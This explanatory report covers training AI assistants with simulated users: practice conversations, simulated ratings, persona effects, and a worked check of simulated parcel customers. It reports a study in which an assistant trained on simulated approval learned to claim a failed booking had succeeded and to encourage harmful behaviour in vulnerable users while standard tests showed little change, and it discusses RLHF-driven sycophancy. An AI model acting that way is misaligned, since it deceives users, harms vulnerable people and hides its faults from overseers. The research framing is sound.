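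| Simulated user in training | WildBench requirements met | Wins against original assistant, WildBench | Wins against original assistant, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play from a real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

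Training with the basic role-play user raised the assistant's score in conversations with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people couldn't detect any improvement. With the fine-tuned user, the same assistant scored 72.9, while an assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 82.5. A developer who tests an assistant only with the simulated user it was trained with could therefore see a large improvement that doesn't exist for real users.

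Personas helped a little. The assistant trained with them performed about as well as the one trained from real opening messages, but lost to the one trained with the fine-tuned user 58.5% of the time. Using a larger, newer model for the role-play did not improve results significantly, but using a larger model for the fine-tuned user did.

WildBench probably favours the fine-tuned user, because the benchmark's tasks and that user's training messages both came from WildChat. The experiment with people avoids most of this problem, but it covered only writing tasks. The benefits on WildBench were largest in open-ended work such as creative writing, with no clear difference in maths or coding. The study measured helpfulness but did not measure safety.

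Realistic users had a much smaller advantage in another experiment on the same benchmark. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the assistant met 28.8% of the requirements before practice, 39.8% after practice with a prompted simulated user, and 40.6% after practice with one fine-tuned on WildChat. All of the practice conversations began with a real user's message, which may have made the prompted user more useful. The models were also smaller than those in the study by Suh and colleagues. Prompted users can therefore help, and the extra benefit of realistic ones varies with the set-up.

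One likely reason for poor results is that prompted simulated users give agents what *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* calls an "easy mode". To make practice harder, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a simulated user on human conversations and on 13 behaviours found in them, such as refusing to clarify a request or gradually changing the requirements. Agents that practised with it averaged 29.5 points across nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents that practised with GPT-5.5. The comparison included no human users, so it shows only that the agents coped better with unfamiliar simulated ones.

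The new simulated user scored 99.4 out of 100 for matching its persona, barely above GPT-5.5's 99.3. Its biggest advantages over Claude Opus 5, the strongest competitor, were in how it exchanged and paced information. When models are trained on simulated users, whether the simulated customer Dana sounds blunt may matter less than whether she holds back her order number when a real customer would.

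### Learning from simulated ratings

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same rating experiment with people and with simulated versions of them. They returned to 530 people in 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier, and compared four assistants based on Llama 3.1: the ordinary model, one fine-tuned on everyone's earlier ratings, one that also learned a separate numerical code for each person, and an ordinary model with a description of the person in its prompt.

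Each participant talked to all four assistants without knowing which was which, then ranked them. They did this for four subjects: anything they liked, their values, a controversy and their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographics, values and stated wishes for how AI should behave. In one version it read the participant's conversations and ranked the assistants, and in the other it held its own conversations before ranking them.

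| | People | GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | GPT-4o, holding its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same favourite as the person | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Favourite was listed first | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Favourite was listed last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

Random guessing would pick a person's favourite assistant 25% of the time. The 68.8% for people is how often the assistant they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in the same session, so it is a demanding standard.

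The simulated users did much better on the overall ranking. Like people, they preferred both fine-tuned assistants to the ordinary one and put the prompted one last. The strength of their preference for each assistant correlated with the human figures at 0.98 or 0.99, although a high correlation is easier to reach with only four assistants. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order of the assistants, so the bias towards the first one largely cancelled out in the overall ranking. The bias still made the individual preferences that a personalised assistant learns from less accurate.

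The conversations differed too. A language model rated simulated users' messages as more sycophantic than real users' messages (3.4 versus 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 10) and less natural (2.3 versus 7.3). Simulated users also covered a narrower range of topics, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing, and avoided some sensitive topics that real users raised, such as abortion.

These differences changed how the assistants behaved. More sycophantic messages from human users tended to lead to more sycophantic replies, while those from simulated users tended to lead to less sycophantic ones. A developer who used these simulated users to study whether flattery builds up during a conversation could reach the wrong conclusion. However, GPT-4o is old, and Kirk and colleagues used a simple persona prompt, so current simulators may do better.

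Assistants can also learn bad habits from real people's ratings. Fine-tuning on these ratings made the assistants more sycophantic (by 0.5 points out of 10) and more inclined to act like a friend (by 0.6), and people rewarded both. The simulated users rewarded sycophancy about as much as people did, so even perfectly faithful simulated ratings would pass on this preference.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains the mechanism. Developers often train a reward model to predict ratings, then train the assistant to score highly on it. If raters favour answers that agree with what they already believe, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and training the assistant harder can make it agree more and answer less truthfully.

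Whether inflated ratings do harm depends on which answers they inflate. In this invented example, Dana wrongly believes that a nine-day delay entitles her to a refund:

| | Correct refusal | False promise of a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Real customers' rating | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Simulated, every answer inflated by 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Simulated, only agreement inflated by 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Only the last row would teach the assistant to make the false promise.

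Ratings can also come from too narrow a population. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* compares simulated preferences with those of about 268,000 Amazon reviewers, representing the tastes of real and simulated users as points in the same mathematical space. Simulated users based on real people's review histories ranked products with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85, but they covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real range of tastes. Their average similarity to one another was 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real users.

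Personas based on real histories still reduced one measure of the distance between simulated and real preferences by a factor of about thirty compared with invented personas. The study covered product reviews and did not train any assistants, but an assistant trained on such ratings would probably learn mostly majority tastes.

Overly uniform raters can also hide the effects of training an assistant too long against a reward model, when its reward keeps rising but people start to like its answers less. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reproduced this decline with 13 varied simulated raters and random errors added to their ratings, but not with GPT-4 as a single consistent rater. Random errors alone seemed to be enough to reproduce it, so the raters may not have needed realistic personalities.

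In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report the clearest measured harm from simulated ratings. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Because users disliked hearing about the error, the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded.

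In a therapy setting, some users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the others appropriately. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no deterioration.

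The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that a small group of users can teach an assistant harmful behaviour aimed at that group. It doesn't show that unrealistic personas cause manipulation, because the researchers programmed the vulnerable users to reward bad advice. A developer whose simulated population exaggerates gullibility could create this problem by accident, and could fail to notice it if her test population contains no gullible users.

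### Fine-tuning on simulated users' messages

The effect of simulated user turns on safety is the least studied. No published study appears to have trained two versions of the same assistant, one on real users' messages and one on simulated ones, and compared their safety.

The nearest comparison is *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025), which varies the answers instead of the questions. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on about 15,000 questions, with answers written by either people or language models. Both kinds of training weakened the models' safeguards. After training on human answers, the models' harmful replies were often poorly written, whereas training on synthetic answers preserved their quality, which made them more usable. The human answers were only about a third as long as the synthetic ones, which may account for some of the difference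 in quality. Because the questions stayed the same, the experiment can't show what happens when simulated users ask them.

Personas don't necessarily make fine-tuning data more sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to score training sets for sycophancy. A set of maths problems generated with personas scored 0.072 and another maths set scored 0.069, a difference within the margin of error. But in maths data a persona mainly supplies the subject of the problem, so this is weak evidence about conversations in which the persona is bad-tempered.

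A persona prompt can also change the quality of what the model writes. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) prompted models with strings of trait adjectives such as "extremely messy" and "extremely careless", then gave them multiple-choice tests of knowledge, truthfulness and ethics. The models included GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, all now old.

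Low conscientiousness did the most harm, lowering safety-related scores by 20 to 40 percentage points and reducing general knowledge. High extraversion lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common false beliefs, by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1 and 6.8 in Llama 4, but had little effect on general knowledge. A combination of low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism, two of which Dana has, lowered GPT-4.1's score on everyday moral questions by 26.4 points.

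The models may not have lost any ability. Fitz and colleagues told them to respond in a way that matched the description, and a model playing a careless person might get questions wrong on purpose. Low conscientiousness alone substantially lowered general knowledge scores, but the combination that included it lowered them by less than three points, and these results are hard to reconcile. The study also used only one style of prompt, with every adjective at its most extreme, so milder descriptions may have smaller effects.

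The risk is greatest when one model writes a whole conversation in a single pass. Dana's persona might then affect the assistant's replies, which are what the new assistant learns to imitate. The parcel company's setup avoids this because its assistant never sees the persona prompt. But a careless simulated customer could still invent an order number or approve a wrong answer. The developer, comparing careful and careless customers, might then blame the assistant for errors that the persona prompt introduced.

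The table separates what experiments have measured from the harms to safety training that seem likely but remain untested.

| Use of simulated users | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Role-play users can produce gains that disappear with real writers (Suh and colleagues) | An assistant that practises with cooperative users becomes less safe with hostile or evasive ones |
| Ratings | Simulated approval can teach an assistant to deceive users and target vulnerable ones (Williams and colleagues) | Ordinary simulated raters make assistants more sycophantic than human raters would |
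| User turns | Trait prompts lower a model's own safety scores (Fitz and colleagues) | These errors pass into the trained assistant, and its refusals work less well for people missing from the data |

### Checking 1,000 simulated customers

Suppose the developer has 1,000 simulated parcel customers and wants to train a model on them. She also has conversations with 600 real customers who completed a personality inventory and agreed to this use. She sets aside 200 of the real customers for a final test and compares the other 400 with the simulated ones. People who don't know which messages are simulated rate both groups' messages for politeness and anxiety. The results below are invented.

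| | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Average politeness, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Standard deviation of politeness | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Both polite and anxious | 22% | 6% |
| Change in delivery choice when only agreeableness changes | – | 35 points |
| Push back after a refund is granted | 5% | 5% |
| Push back after a refund is refused | 40% | 22% |
| Push back when the assistant correctly disputes a claim | 20% | 21% |
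| Push back when the assistant wrongly disputes a claim | 25% | 50% |

Some difference between the columns would appear by chance. The developer can estimate how much by splitting the 400 real customers into random halves and comparing the halves in the same way.

On average, the simulated customers are slightly too polite. This matters for estimating how often something goes wrong and for fine-tuning, where the assistant will see too few rude messages. It matters much less when searching for individual faults.

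**Spread.** The standard deviation is too small, so the most difficult customers are largely missing. The developer could still use this population to generate varied topics, but she shouldn't use it to estimate failure rates or as a representative training set. Having the model reason before it answers is unlikely to restore the variety. When Xiao and colleagues tried this, the simulated users covered the same share of real people as before.

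Few simulated customers are both worried and polite. An assistant trained on them might learn to notice anxiety only when it comes with complaints, which would be a serious problem for a safety dataset about distress. The developer can write more personas with this rare combination, but then has to check that their messages show both traits. The shortage hardly matters for a stress test with rude customers.

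Changing one personality trait can spill over into unrelated choices. Each prompt says the customer has no preference between morning and evening delivery, but when the developer changes only agreeableness, the share choosing morning shifts by 35 percentage points. She can no longer assume that a difference between agreeable and disagreeable customers comes from agreeableness alone. This matters most for preference data and experiments that compare personalities, and less for a collection of varied opening messages. She should also make some customers careless and count the mistakes in their order details. If mistakes increase, she needs to correct those details before training on the conversations.

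**Reaction to refusal.** The developer cuts off transcripts of real conversations just after the assistant has decided about a refund, and has the simulator write the customer's next message. Refusal raises pushback by 35 points among real customers but only 17 among simulated ones. An assistant that practised with these simulated customers would learn that customers usually accept a refusal. This failure matters when simulated users are used for practice, ratings or multi-turn safety tests, but not when they are used to create datasets of single messages.

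A developer without conversations of her own could use public ones as a rough guide. Naous and colleagues had a model label how WildChat users responded to the assistant's previous reply. About 14% of the users' messages criticised that reply, and only 1.3% praised it. A simulation in which customers say thank you in every other message is probably unrealistic.

**Reaction to disagreement.** The developer separates cases by whether the assistant was right, because Huang's stance gap can miss this difference. The developer's simulated customers react as people do when the assistant is right, but object twice as often when it is wrong. This distorts sycophancy tests and could teach an assistant trained with these customers that objections are usually justified. The developer could ignore this result for a dataset of delivery questions with no disputed facts.

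If the simulated customers will also rate answers, she should have both simulated and real customers rate the same pairs of answers, with each pair shown in both orders. A rater whose favourite changes with the order can't provide useful preference data.

A failed check doesn't always change the result the developer cares about. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, compared three assistants using three simulators. One assistant's sycophancy rate stayed between 38% and 42% across simulators, and the others' rates were also stable. But failure rates were higher with stronger simulators on a separate measure, which covers failures such as replying coldly to a user who has shared vulnerable feelings. Repeating part of a test with a second simulator can show whether a difference between simulators affects that test. Agreement between the simulators is weaker evidence about people, since both may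 have the same fault.

**Human-written test set.** Last, the developer trains the assistant and tests it on the 200 real customers she set aside. She gives it each conversation up to a customer's message and has people grade its next reply. If 84% of its replies to simulated customers are acceptable but only 68% of its replies to real ones are, some of what it learned doesn't carry over to real customers. This check matters for every kind of training because it can reveal faults the earlier comparisons missed.

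Saved conversations can't show how a customer would react to the new assistant's reply, so she also needs a small trial with live users. Even if the assistant makes no dangerous mistakes in 200 conversations, the true rate of such mistakes could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. For safety training, she should add a separate set of messages written by people who were angry, confused or in distress, and report those results separately so that the many easy conversations don't hide them.
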